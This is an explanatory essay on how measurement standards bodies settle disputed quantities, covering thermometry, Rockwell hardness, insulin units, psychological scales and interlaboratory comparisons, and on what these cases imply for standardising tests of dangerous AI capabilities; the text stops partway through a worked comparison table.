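# How Measurement Standards Bodies Reach Agreement on Disputed Quantities, and What This Means for Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities

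## Measurement standards and the bodies that write them

Metrology is the science of measurement, including units, instruments and the comparison of results. A kilogram of flour is the same amount in Lisbon as in Osaka because governments agreed on what a kilogram is and pay laboratories to keep the world's scales in line with it. Scientists, engineers and companies had more trouble agreeing on how to measure temperature, software quality and the accuracy of fingerprint and face recognition, and they still disagree on some points.

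Developers and governments now test whether an AI system could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They have no shared names for these tests, and two laboratories that examine the same system may report results that nobody can compare.

### Three things called "standards"

A "standard" can be a reference, a document or a requirement, and arguments about AI testing often slide from one to another.

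In the strict sense, a measurement standard is a unit or a physical reference with a known value, against which people check their instruments. Until 2019 the standard for the kilogram was a metal cylinder in a vault outside Paris. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has sold jars of peanut butter with a certified composition so that food laboratories can check the accuracy of their analyses.

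A documentary standard is a published text that fixes terms, methods or requirements. NIST describes it as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process" that experts develop and a recognised professional organisation typically approves and publishes. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) adopt that definition and stress that a standard depends on consensus among subject experts.

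A required threshold is a number that a law, a contract or a company's policy obliges someone to meet. Emission standards for cars are an example.

Drink-driving law uses a physical reference, a documentary standard and a legal limit. A technician checks a breath analyser against the physical reference, a gas of known alcohol content. The manufacturer designed the device to the documentary standard, a published specification. The legislature chose the limit, which in most US states is 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. The chemist who certified the gas has no special authority on what the limit should be.

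### The bodies

Seventeen states created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French initials) when they signed the Metre Convention in Paris in 1875. The BIPM maintains the International System of Units and organises comparisons in which national laboratories measure the same thing to see how far their results differ.

Most industrial countries have a national laboratory that does the corresponding work at home. The American one is NIST, which Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. NIST calibrates instruments, sells reference materials, and writes guidance in fields such as computer security. Companies mostly follow that guidance by choice, since NIST is not a regulator.

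Two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish many of the documentary standards used in world trade. Their members are national bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution. The US member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, so NIST can send experts to a committee but does not cast the American vote. National bodies comment and vote on drafts under rules that require consensus but not unanimity. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose groups write the standards on software quality, biometrics and AI.

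Even the vocabulary of measurement takes long negotiation. Eight organisations, including the BIPM, ISO and IEC, maintain it through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which dates from 1997. National bodies had from April to July 2026 to vote on the draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026). An earlier draft had drawn more than 750 comments, according to JCGM minutes. The drafters dropped the word "magnitude", which translates badly and which some people treat as a synonym for "quantity". They consulted the member organisations on the definition of "measurement" and kept the existing one.

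They also had to decide whether properties that can only be ranked can be measured, and they kept the existing position that they can. This is relevant to AI because a developer who rates a model's hacking skill as low, medium or high is only ranking it. High is above medium, but by no stated amount.

An ISO standard is voluntary when published but can gain legal force if a regulator cites it. On the cover of the draft vocabulary, ISO/IEC warn reviewers that national regulations may one day refer to such texts. People who expect a document to end up in law read its definitions with more suspicion.

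### The US centre for AI testing and its names

A centre within NIST tests advanced AI systems, and it has had three names in a short life.

| Name | In use | A document or test from that period |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | until June 2025 | a joint test with the UK's institute of a model before its release |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to 2026 | an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model |
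| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | from 2026 | a draft on "SI-driven uplift" |

The Department of Commerce announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025 (Abdu and Jacobs). NIST (2025) said the centre would stay inside the institute and act as industry's main government contact for testing.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's present tasks. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, and works with NIST staff to secure US "dominance" of international AI standards. The centre is therefore a measurement body with a stake in the outcome, and its foreign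 counterparts can see these aims because the page is public.

The latest name uses the vocabulary of The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing definition of AI in US law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but the federal term doesn't depend on how capable a system is and would cover a program that recommends films.

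The order applies to non-statutory documents, so existing laws still refer to AI. Giella found both the old and new terms on several agencies' websites, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

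The NIST centre's draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, open for comment until 22 February 2027, uses "SI" to refer to AI, and it appears in the same news list as older items from CAISI. Metrologists have long used "SI" for the International System of Units, so the abbreviation now has two meanings at the US national measurement institute.

### Measurand, uncertainty and traceability

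A workshop wants to know the length of a steel rod. Steel expands as it warms, so the rod has no single length until someone names a temperature. Engineers by convention quote lengths at 20 °C, and the document that lays this down is ISO's standard number 1. The length at 20 °C is the measurand, the quantity that the workshop intends to measure. JCGM's *VIM3 2.3 measurand* uses this very case: if the rod is at 23 °C, its length at that moment differs from the measurand, and someone has to correct for the difference. To a close approximation,

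L₂₀ = L₂₃ × (1 − 3α)

where L₂₃ is the length at 23 °C and α is the fraction by which steel grows per degree, about 12 millionths. For a rod one metre long the correction comes to 36 micrometres, roughly half the width of a human hair.

Measurement uncertainty is a stated range or spread that shows how far a result may reasonably lie from the value sought. Suppose the thermometer is typically off by half a degree, which shifts the answer by 6 micrometres. Suppose also that the figure for α is off by one millionth, which shifts it by 3, and that the length gauge is off by 5. If these errors are independent, metrologists add their squares and take the square root, which gives √(6² + 3² + 5²), or a little over 8 micrometres. The workshop reports that figure along with the length.

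Suppose the customer did not specify a temperature. The rod's length changes by 120 micrometres between 15 °C and 25 °C, more than ten times the uncertainty just calculated. A better gauge would not reduce this additional uncertainty, because it comes from an incomplete description of the measurand. Metrologists call it definitional uncertainty.

Traceability is an unbroken chain of calibrations that links a result to an agreed reference. For example, a workshop checks its gauge against a steel block. A calibration laboratory has compared that block with a better one, and a national laboratory has measured the better one with a laser, which links the chain to the definition of the metre. Each step adds some uncertainty. If a link is missing, the result may still be right, but people outside the workshop have little reason to rely on it.

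### Three disputes that people run together

When people fight over a measurement, they may disagree about what the quantity is, about how to measure it, or about what anyone may use the number for. Drink-driving again supplies an example of each:

- **What the quantity is:** should the law look at alcohol in the blood, or at how badly a person drives after drinking?
- **How to measure it:** is a breath reading, multiplied by a fixed ratio, a good enough stand-in for a blood sample?
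- **What the number may be used for:** should a driver lose a licence at 0.08, or already at 0.05?

Disputes about how to measure alcohol are worth separating from disputes about the legal limit, because they are resolved differently. Experiments can resolve much of the argument about breath and blood. They can also inform the choice between 0.08 and 0.05, but that choice depends too on how much risk a society will accept and whom it is willing to inconvenience. In practice, the two kinds of dispute affect each other. Someone who stands to lose from a threshold has a motive to attack the method behind it, though the criticism may still be correct.

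### Tests of dangerous AI capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI system could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. In some tests, the system works alone on a task, such as breaking into a computer network. Others measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have.

A taxonomy of such tests would be an agreed set of categories and names for the capabilities and the tests that measure them. A useful entry on help with growing a virus, for example, would have to specify who counts as a novice, what the comparison group may use, how long everyone has and what counts as success. It would also have to specify which tools the AI system gets, how many attempts it has and how hard the testers work to bring out its best performance. These conditions are part of the definition of what is being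 measured, as temperature is for the steel rod. A score reported without them has a large definitional uncertainty, however carefully the testers counted the right answers.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, describes how companies and regulators set risk thresholds in terms of measurable indicators, including test results. For example, they might count a system's ability to substantially help with cyberattacks as an unacceptable risk. The paper calls for a metrology of AI risk, with precise and repeatable measurements, partly because imprecise measurements force everyone to keep large safety margins.

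Developers want comparable results because they base release decisions on them, and because they would not have to repeat tests for each government if several accepted the same result. Song and colleagues say that even competitors may gain from sharing carefully defined thresholds. Governments want to know whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's, or whether a foreign model has caught up with domestic ones. Independent evaluators need comparable methods to check each other's work. Without them, a disagreement between two teams is hard to interpret, because small choices in test design can greatly change the result, as Song and colleagues note for tests of AI systems' values.

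There is still little common ground. The same agenda has a glossary, but its contributors found so many non-equivalent definitions in use that they offer theirs only as a guide to their own text. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". A report that NIST published lists terminology and taxonomy, along with testing methods and metrics, among the areas that urgently need standards. The voluntary safety pact that the heads of the largest US AI companies signed in September 2026 also does little to make evaluations comparable. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

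Abdu and Jacobs accept that comparing AI evaluations to standards can be useful, but they criticise how companies and governments now use the comparison. The companies that build and sell AI also design and promote many of the tests, and they use the results in marketing and policy debates. Abdu and Jacobs argue that talking about such tests as if they were standards gives them an authority that real standards earn through deliberation among subject experts, and moves decisions away from the people who would normally make them. This is a strong objection to treating any current test as a standard. It is a weaker objection to trying to write one, and Abdu and Jacobs themselves point out that standards and evaluations have a long shared history in other technical fields.

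Anyone who does try will soon have to define the measurand, even for a percentage of right answers. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two laboratories could therefore publish the same percentage but have measured different things. If a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy on that run is exactly 75%. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the same 75% has a standard uncertainty of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, and even that holds only if the 200 questions are a random sample of the wider population.

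## Defining a quantity by an agreed procedure

The workshop with the steel rod could correct its reading to 20 °C because reliable thermometers already existed. The makers of the first thermometers had nothing to check theirs against, because checking a thermometer requires knowing the temperature, and without a thermometer people can judge only roughly how warm or cold something is.

### Which thermometer to believe

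The philosopher Hasok Chang examined this circle in a 2004 book and called it the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, lays out the problem. An experimenter wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, that nobody can observe directly, but can observe Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. Inferring X from Y requires a law, X = f(Y). Testing that law requires values of both X and Y, but the experimenter can't get values of X without the law.

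The choice of fluid visibly affected the readings. Suppose a maker fills one tube with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, marks 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point on each, and divides the space between the marks evenly. The three agree at 0 and 100, but when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26.

Jean-André De Luc tried in 1772 to find the true temperature by calculation. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give a temperature exactly halfway between them, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water read 38.6, 33.7 and 19.2 in the mixture, so De Luc chose mercury. But he had to assume that water takes the same amount of heat to warm from 5 to 10 degrees as from 70 to 75. Using different theories of heat, René-Just Haüy argued in 1803 that the mixture was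 really cooler than De Luc's figure, and John Dalton argued in 1808 that it was hotter. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in 1821 that an air thermometer gives the true temperature, using assumptions about caloric, the fluid that many physicists then took heat to be. All these answers depended on assumptions about heat that physicists needed thermometers to test.

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist who published his results in 1847, asked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied something that ought not to matter. He called this agreement comparability. If instruments of one type give different readings for the same situation, they can't all be right. Regnault did not try to prove that any thermometer showed the true temperature, and Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) describes his demand as more modest and more testable.

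Mercury thermometers failed. Regnault compared tubes made of different glass. All of them agreed with an air thermometer at 100 °C, but above that they read too high or too low by these amounts, in degrees:

| Glass around the mercury | Air thermometer at 150 °C | at 250 °C | at 350 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | 0.40 high | 3.00 high | 10.50 high |
| Ordinary glass | 0.20 low | 0.05 high | 4.00 high |
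| Green glass | 0.30 high | 1.85 high | – |
| Swedish glass | 0.15 high | 1.44 high | – |

The glass in a mercury thermometer expands along with the mercury, so the reading depends on the difference between the two expansions. Different glasses expand differently. Two mercury thermometers that were both correct at freezing and boiling were 6.5 degrees apart at 350 °C.

Regnault tested the air thermometer, which shows temperature by the pressure of a trapped volume of air, by varying the density of the air. One instrument held air at 763 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point and another at 583. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even near 340 °C. Air responds to warming about twenty times as strongly as mercury does, so the behaviour of the glass matters much less. Replacing the air with an acid gas shifted the reading by almost 3 degrees at 320 °C, so the description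 had to specify an air thermometer rather than just a gas thermometer.

The test needed hardly any theory of heat, so people with rival theories could accept its result. Its one assumption was that a real property has a single value in a given situation. The test would have been inconclusive if two types of thermometer had each passed but disagreed with each other, or if none had passed. According to NYU's notes on a later chapter, Regnault never showed that air expands evenly with temperature, and his comparisons stopped at about 340 °C.

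### Better standards from provisional ones

Chang calls the process that took scientists from there to the modern scale epistemic iteration. They adopt a provisional standard that they can't fully justify, use it to learn enough to build a better one, and then correct the old standard against the new one. At first people had only their sense of hot and cold, but it was good enough to show that the fluid in a tube rises as things get warmer. This gave them a reason to trust the tube, and they could then use it to correct their sense of touch. The same lukewarm water, for example, feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cool to one that has been in a hot bath.

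A numerical temperature scale required fixed points, and the boiling point of water was hard to fix precisely. Water with little dissolved air, in a very clean vessel, can heat past its usual boiling point before it boils. Henry Cavendish's remedy, quoted in NYU's notes, was to expose the thermometer only to the steam, so even this "natural" fixed point depended on a specified procedure.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, went on to define temperature through the theory of heat and work, without reference to any particular substance. The definition did not supply an instrument, so Thomson and James Joule had to use existing thermometers to find out how far real air departs from the ideal gas of the theory. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, their experiments established that Regnault's air thermometers agree in practice with the thermodynamic scale. This gave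 theoretical support to an instrument that Regnault had chosen only for its consistency.

In 1896 the physicist Ernst Mach drew a more sceptical conclusion, that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* objects that such views treat the choice of a standard as arbitrary and static, while in practice scientists keep revising their standards. Mach was right that someone had to choose, but the choice of air was far from arbitrary, since mercury had failed a test that air passed.

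### Rockwell hardness

Temperature eventually acquired a theory that fixed it apart from any one instrument. Rockwell hardness has never had one. Stanley P. Rockwell invented the test in 1919 in a ball-bearing factory, to check the metal rings in which the balls run, and it became the most widely used acceptance test for metal products. Low (2001), in *Rockwell Hardness Measurement of Metallic Materials*, a NIST guide, and Liggett, Low and colleagues (2000), in *Capability in Rockwell C Scale Hardness*, set out the procedure. For the C scale, which covers hard steels, it runs as follows:

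1. The machine lowers a diamond cone onto the metal. The cone has an angle of 120° and a rounded tip with a radius of 0.2 millimetres.
2. It presses with a preliminary force of 98.07 newtons, the weight of 10 kilograms, holds it for a set time, and measures the depth of the tip.
3. It raises the force at a set rate to 1,471 newtons, the weight of 150 kilograms, and holds that for a set time.
4. It returns to the preliminary force, waits again, and measures the depth a second time.

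The hardness number depends on the difference between the two depths, h, in millimetres:

HRC = 100 − h / 0.002

If the tip ends up 0.1 millimetres deeper than at the first measurement, the steel has a hardness of 50 HRC. One point on the scale is 0.002 millimetres of depth. The US test method defines thirty such scales, each with its own combination of indenter and forces.

With steps this small, the waiting times affect the result. Metal creeps under load, so the tip keeps sinking while the force stays constant. A longer hold at the full force gives a deeper dent and a lower number. A longer hold at the preliminary force raises the number, because more of the sinking happens before the first depth measurement. After the machine removes the extra force, the metal springs back a little, so a longer final wait also raises the number. The hold at full force generally has the largest effect.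 How fast the force rises also matters, especially when it rises very slowly. Low warns that two machines can both pass their routine checks and still disagree enough that one accepts a part the other rejects.

Nobody can settle such a disagreement by measuring the "real" Rockwell hardness another way. *Rockwell Hardness*, by Low, Gettings and colleagues, states that Rockwell hardness is not a fundamental property of the material and that no independent method of measuring it exists. The chain of calibrations therefore ends in a written definition that specifies the indenter and the testing cycle, and in a machine that carries it out as exactly as possible.

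For decades the United States had no such machine at the national level. A handful of companies sold test blocks, pieces of steel with a stated hardness, and users adjusted their testers until they read the blocks correctly. An early NIST study found that blocks from different makers with similar stated values could differ by more than the permitted tolerance. *A New Era for Hardness Testing* (Dusharme, 1999), a trade-press account, reports that people in the industry called adjusting testers this way "block chasing". One manufacturer's representative blamed it for a one-point jump in American readings during the 1960s, when the blocks drifted and users adjusted their testers to match. Another said that 90 percent of the testers in use applied the wrong force or measured depth incorrectly.

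These differences caused little trouble in trade while everybody knew the usual offsets. Pressure to change came from quality rules that required traceability to a national standard, which American suppliers of test blocks could not show. At the request of industry and of the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), which publishes the US test method, NIST bought a standardising machine from the Italian national laboratory in 1991, improved it, and began selling reference blocks in June 1998. The NIST scale agreed well with those of other countries but not with the one American industry had been using. Hard steel read 0.5 to 1 point higher on the new scale, with the largest gap near the top.

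The same part that had measured 59.5 might now measure 60.2 and fail a contract with a maximum of 60. Dusharme quotes a manager at a tester manufacturer who advised just changing the number on the drawing and printing the old and new values side by side for a while. That was sensible advice, since the steel performed as before. ASTM later required blocks traceable to NIST wherever NIST supplied them, and some users had to buy a new diamond before their machines would pass.

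Revising the test method was harder. The old text set a maximum of three seconds for the hold at full force but no minimum, and some automated testers held it for half a second. The committee proposed four seconds, plus or minus one, then widened the margin to two after companies objected that longer cycles would reduce the number of parts they could test in a shift. A maker of testers with adjustable force accused a competitor of pushing to ban such testers for commercial reasons. Committee members also disagreed about whether every diamond had to be measured individually. An opponent of individual measurement said NIST had picked a dozen diamonds that met the specification on paper and found that they did not perform alike. If so, the written definition still left out something about the diamond that affects the result.

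American industry's old scale was wrong only where testers departed from the standard, such as by applying the wrong force, which a force gauge could detect. When two laboratories both followed the text but chose different permitted waiting times, neither was closer to the truth. NIST's scale prevailed because NIST had the better-controlled machine, foreign laboratories agreed with it, and customers wanted traceability. A worldwide comparison in 1999 still found significant differences between national scales. Low traced them mainly to different testing cycles and diamonds, and reported that no international definition existed.

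### Units of insulin

For medicines made from living material, the agreed procedure needs a physical sample as well as written instructions. Many of these substances are too complex for chemists to characterise fully, and a milligram of one batch may have a stronger effect than a milligram of the next. NIBSC, a British laboratory that makes biological reference materials, explains that units such as the gram can't express the activity of such products. Laboratories have to measure that activity by the product's effect on a living or immunological system, and those systems vary.

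Doctors began giving insulin to diabetics in 1922 and needed a unit for it at once, since too much can kill. A document in the University of Toronto Libraries records a committee's resolution to define a unit as one third of the insulin dose that lowers an animal's blood sugar by a set amount. Like Rockwell's test, this defines a quantity by a procedure, but it uses a rabbit instead of steel. Rabbits differ with breed, feeding and season, so two laboratories that follow the same instructions can get different units.

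The remedy was to stop treating the animal as the standard. The League of Nations Health Organisation's *The Biological standardisation of insulin* (1926) reported on the preparation of an international standard, a stock of insulin against which laboratories could compare their own, and on the definition of the unit. Once such a reference exists, a laboratory tests it alongside the new batch, on similar animals under the same conditions, and looks for doses with equal effect:

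potency of batch = potency of reference × (dose of reference / dose of batch)

Suppose the agreement assigns 8 units to each milligram of the reference. If 0.10 milligrams of the reference lowers blood sugar as much as 0.05 milligrams of the batch, the batch has 16 units per milligram. If the rabbits in another laboratory are more sensitive and need only 0.08 milligrams of the reference and 0.04 milligrams of the batch, the ratio is still 2, so their sensitivity cancels out and the result is still 16 units per milligram.

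It cancels only if the batch and the reference act in the same way, so that one behaves like a diluted version of the other at every dose. If the batch contained something else that also lowered blood sugar, the ratio could change with the dose, and a single potency figure would be misleading. The number of units per milligram is chosen, much as the mass of the old metal kilogram was defined to be one kilogram.

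Governments have written this unit into law. The version of the Government of Canada's *Food and Drug Regulations* (2006) that applied until June 2025 adopted the international standard as the Canadian one and equated each labelled unit of insulin with one International Unit. *Insulin Assays*, a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia, still prescribes a rabbit blood-sugar test to determine the potency of the reference standards.

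### What the agreement covers

A buyer and a seller who accept a quantity defined by a procedure can settle a dispute without a theory of hardness or of how insulin works. They can also speak of errors, as long as "error" means a departure from the procedure or the reference. But they can't claim that the number is the true amount of something that exists apart from the procedure, or that another test with a similar name should agree with it.

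Engineers also can't tell from the number alone how a product will perform. They use Rockwell hardness to check aircraft landing gear, which snaps after too much heat treatment and bends after too little. Liggett and colleagues note that no quantitative model connects the hardness number with the behaviour of landing gear under stress, so only experiments can establish the link, and a published relation may not hold for every class of steel. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Rockwell Hardness of Metallic Materials* says only that hardness "may correlate" with strength and resistance to wear. The corresponding question for psychological tests, and now for AI tests, is construct validity. A tighter procedure doesn't answer it, because two laboratories can agree to a tenth of a point on a number that doesn't predict anything.

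In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman tried to remove the gap by definition. He held that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, a view philosophers call operationalism. Length measured by ruler and length measured by light pulse would then strictly be two quantities, and Regnault's four kinds of mercury thermometer would measure four kinds of temperature. One fault of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it makes every measuring operation automatically reliable. Regnault could reject mercury only because he assumed that all his thermometers were meant to measure the same quantity.

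Arithmetic on hardness numbers also needs care. Steel at 60 HRC is not twice as hard as steel at 30 HRC in any useful sense. The corresponding depth differences are 0.08 and 0.14 millimetres, and the formula subtracts from 100 only so that harder metals score higher. When psychologists began to put numbers on sensations, the dispute was over this same question of which calculations are valid.

### The committee that could not agree on sensation

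Gustav Fechner had proposed a scale of sensation in 1860. Suppose a listener notices a sound getting louder only when its intensity rises by 10 percent, whatever the starting level. After n such just noticeable steps the intensity is

I = I₀ × 1.1ⁿ, so that n = log(I / I₀) / log 1.1

If every step adds the same amount of sensation, the strength of the sensation is proportional to the number of steps, n, and therefore to the logarithm of the intensity. The experiments can support the 10 percent figure, but the claim that the steps feel equally large is an assumption.

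In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to consider whether quantitative estimates of sensory events are possible. Allan Ferguson, after whom the committee is usually named, published an article on the subject in Nature (1932) that September. The committee reported in 1938 and again in 1940 without reaching agreement.

The physicists relied on Norman Campbell's theory of measurement, which *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (Reese, 1943) explains and criticises. Campbell required that experiments can put objects in a consistent order and that some physical operation on them behaves like addition. Weight qualifies because two stones on one pan outweigh either alone, the order in which they go on makes no difference, and equal stones can replace each other. Density has no such operation, but it follows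 from a law that connects mass and volume, which each have one. Campbell argued that sensations have neither an operation like addition nor a suitable law. Nobody can physically add one loudness to another, and the regularities that psychologists had found were not universal enough to count as laws, so they had shown only that sensations can be ordered. J. Guild, the most severe of the critics, wrote that to call this measurement "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse".

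Guild applied the rule to physics too. He said that temperature is not measurable in the strict sense either, since no operation adds temperatures, but that it becomes measurable in the broad sense once people adopt a scale by convention. This concession weakened the physicists' case, because they now had to explain why a convention could be enough for temperature but never for loudness. Campbell pointed to the lack of firm laws, which is a criticism of psychology in 1940 more than of sensation.

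On the psychologists' side, R. J. Bartlett accepted that sensation fails the test for measurement if addition has to mean putting equal things physically together, but he questioned whether it has to. Reese added that Campbell's own logical conditions do not include physical juxtaposition, and suspected that physicists had come to require it out of habit because it worked for lengths and weights. One can count two groups of objects together when one is in London and the other in New York. The inductances of electrical coils placed together in a circuit do not simply add, because the coils influence each other, yet physicists have other ways to measure inductance fundamentally. So "addition" should mean any operation that experiments show to obey the rules. This is a good argument, but it did not supply such an operation for sensation. Campbell was willing to count playing sounds to different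 ears, or shining two lights on one surface, as ways of combining stimuli, but the rules of addition do not always hold, at least for brightness.

The final report conceded that new facts might change the minds of some members, perhaps all, but added that no experimental method then in general use could establish such facts. In thermometry, rival theorists could accept Regnault's test because it did not depend on their theories. The committee had no such test, and its members disagreed about what would count as one.

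### Stevens's scales and their critics

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the American psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had built scales of loudness, tried to resolve the dispute by defining measurement broadly, as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. The useful question was then which kind of scale the rules produce, and he determined this by how far the numbers can be changed without losing information.

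| Scale | What the numbers convey | Permitted changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | membership of a class | any one-to-one relabelling | code numbers for blood groups |
| Ordinal | order | any change that keeps the order | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | order and equal differences | multiply by a positive number, add a constant | degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | order, equal differences and ratios | multiply by a positive number | kelvins, metres |

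The table shows why 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, so the first number is no longer twice the second. Stevens also used the scale types to say which statistics a researcher may use. For example, the item at the median stays there under any change to the numbers that keeps their order, but the item at the mean may not. Scientists and philosophers largely accepted the classification, and it is still the usual way to teach the subject.

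They were less ready to accept the definition of measurement. Campbell and other physicists denied that sorting or ranking is measurement. Even the standard example of an ordinal scale, Friedrich Mohs's ranking of minerals by which scratches which, is doubtful by Campbell's rules. Reese reports that some pairs of minerals cannot scratch each other but differ in their ability to scratch a third, so the test does not give a consistent order. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval* makes a different objection, that Stevens's classification is too coarse to guide research. A scientist may have fair evidence that the steps of a scale are roughly equal without being able to prove it, and the classification has no category for that case.

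The most damaging criticism comes from Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*. A quantitative science must show that an attribute has quantitative structure and build procedures to estimate its amount. Michell argues that psychologists had neglected the first task since Fechner, and that Stevens's definition gave them an excuse, because any consistent rule for assigning numbers now counted as measurement. He seems right about the definition, since a rule that gives every listener's answer a number from 1 to 7 satisfies it whether or not loudness comes in equal steps.

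The physicists of 1940 were not necessarily right about sensation. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to construct additive scales without any operation that joins two objects. Their method, conjoint measurement, starts from attributes that jointly produce an effect, as the intensity and frequency of a tone produce its loudness. A listener only has to rank the tones by loudness. If the rankings follow certain patterns, and only then, there are numbers for intensity and for frequency whose sums reproduce the whole order. One of these patterns is that if a more intense tone sounds louder at one frequency, it also sounds louder at every other. This is close to the kind of method that the Ferguson committee had said did not exist, and unlike Stevens's definition, it can show that an attribute has no additive scale.

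Researchers still dispute how often psychologists have carried out such tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michell has continued to argue that psychologists mostly assume the quantitative structure. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that the statistical models behind modern questionnaires do test it indirectly, because a model that assumes a quantity can fail to fit people's answers.

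## Bringing laboratories into agreement

Mass easily passes the test that sensation failed in 1940, but national laboratories can still get different masses for the same piece of metal. They agree on what mass is and disagree only about whose measurement to believe, and they have a routine for dealing with such disagreements.

### The arrangement of 1999

A manufacturer in Brazil checks its gauges against Brazilian standards, and a customer in Germany has to decide whether to trust the calibration certificate. Repeating every foreign calibration would be slow and expensive, so the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the BIPM, drew up a Mutual Recognition Arrangement. The arrangement's aims include establishing how closely national standards agree and having laboratories recognise each other's certificates, according to *The essential points of the BIPM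 Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, a summary from Ireland's NSAI.

Thirty-eight member states and two international organisations signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA) in 1999, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). By mid-2025 the arrangement had 258 participants and 1,956 recorded comparisons, according to the *Report of the 20th meeting* (2025) of the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), where the national laboratories' mass specialists meet.

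### How a comparison runs

BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the rules for these interlaboratory comparisons. One institute acts as the pilot laboratory and writes the protocol. The protocol describes the item and how to handle it, lists the main sources of uncertainty that every participant must evaluate, and specifies how the pilot will calculate the reference value.

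The item may travel from one laboratory to the next, or each laboratory may send its own item to the pilot laboratory. The protocol doesn't specify how participants produce their unit. Mass, unlike Rockwell hardness, does not depend on an agreed procedure, so two laboratories that use different methods should get the same answer. Their agreement is better evidence if the methods have little in common.

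Participants have six weeks after measuring to send in their results. The pilot doesn't accept a value without a complete uncertainty budget, which lists every known source of error and its size. If a result looks anomalous, the pilot asks the laboratory to check its arithmetic but doesn't reveal how large the anomaly is or whether the value is too high or too low. A laboratory that knew its value was too high would look for mistakes that made it too high, and would probably stop at the first one it found. If the laboratory finds no numerical error, the result stands.

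The participants then see each other's results in a confidential draft. After that, a laboratory can withdraw a poor result only if the cause lies outside its own performance, such as drift in the travelling item. It may ask for a new comparison with one other laboratory, which counts as a separate exercise. If a result contradicts the accuracy a laboratory claims in the BIPM's public database, the laboratory's regional organisation has 90 days to present a plan to correct the problem. If the plan doesn't resolve the problem within six months of its detection, the organisation must ask for the database entry to be suspended.

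### The weighted mean and the chi-squared test

The reference value is usually a weighted mean, in which more precise results count for more. For results xᵢ with standard uncertainties uᵢ,

x̄ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / uᵢ²

u(x̄) = 1 / √(Σ wᵢ)

A laboratory's degree of equivalence is its deviation from the reference value, together with the uncertainty of that deviation at a 95 percent level of confidence. For independent results that all contribute to the mean, this is

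dᵢ = xᵢ − x̄, with uncertainty Uᵢ = 2√(uᵢ² − u(x̄)²)

The minus sign under the root is there because each laboratory's own result has pulled the mean towards itself.

The chi-squared test checks whether the results scatter more than their stated uncertainties can explain:

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / uᵢ²

If the uncertainties are right, χ² should come out near the number of results minus one, which statisticians call the degrees of freedom.

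Suppose three laboratories measure the same item and report 10.00, 10.03 and 10.10. The weighted mean is 10.030, with a standard uncertainty of 0.013.

| Laboratory | Result | Standard uncertainty | Share of the weight | Degree of equivalence | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
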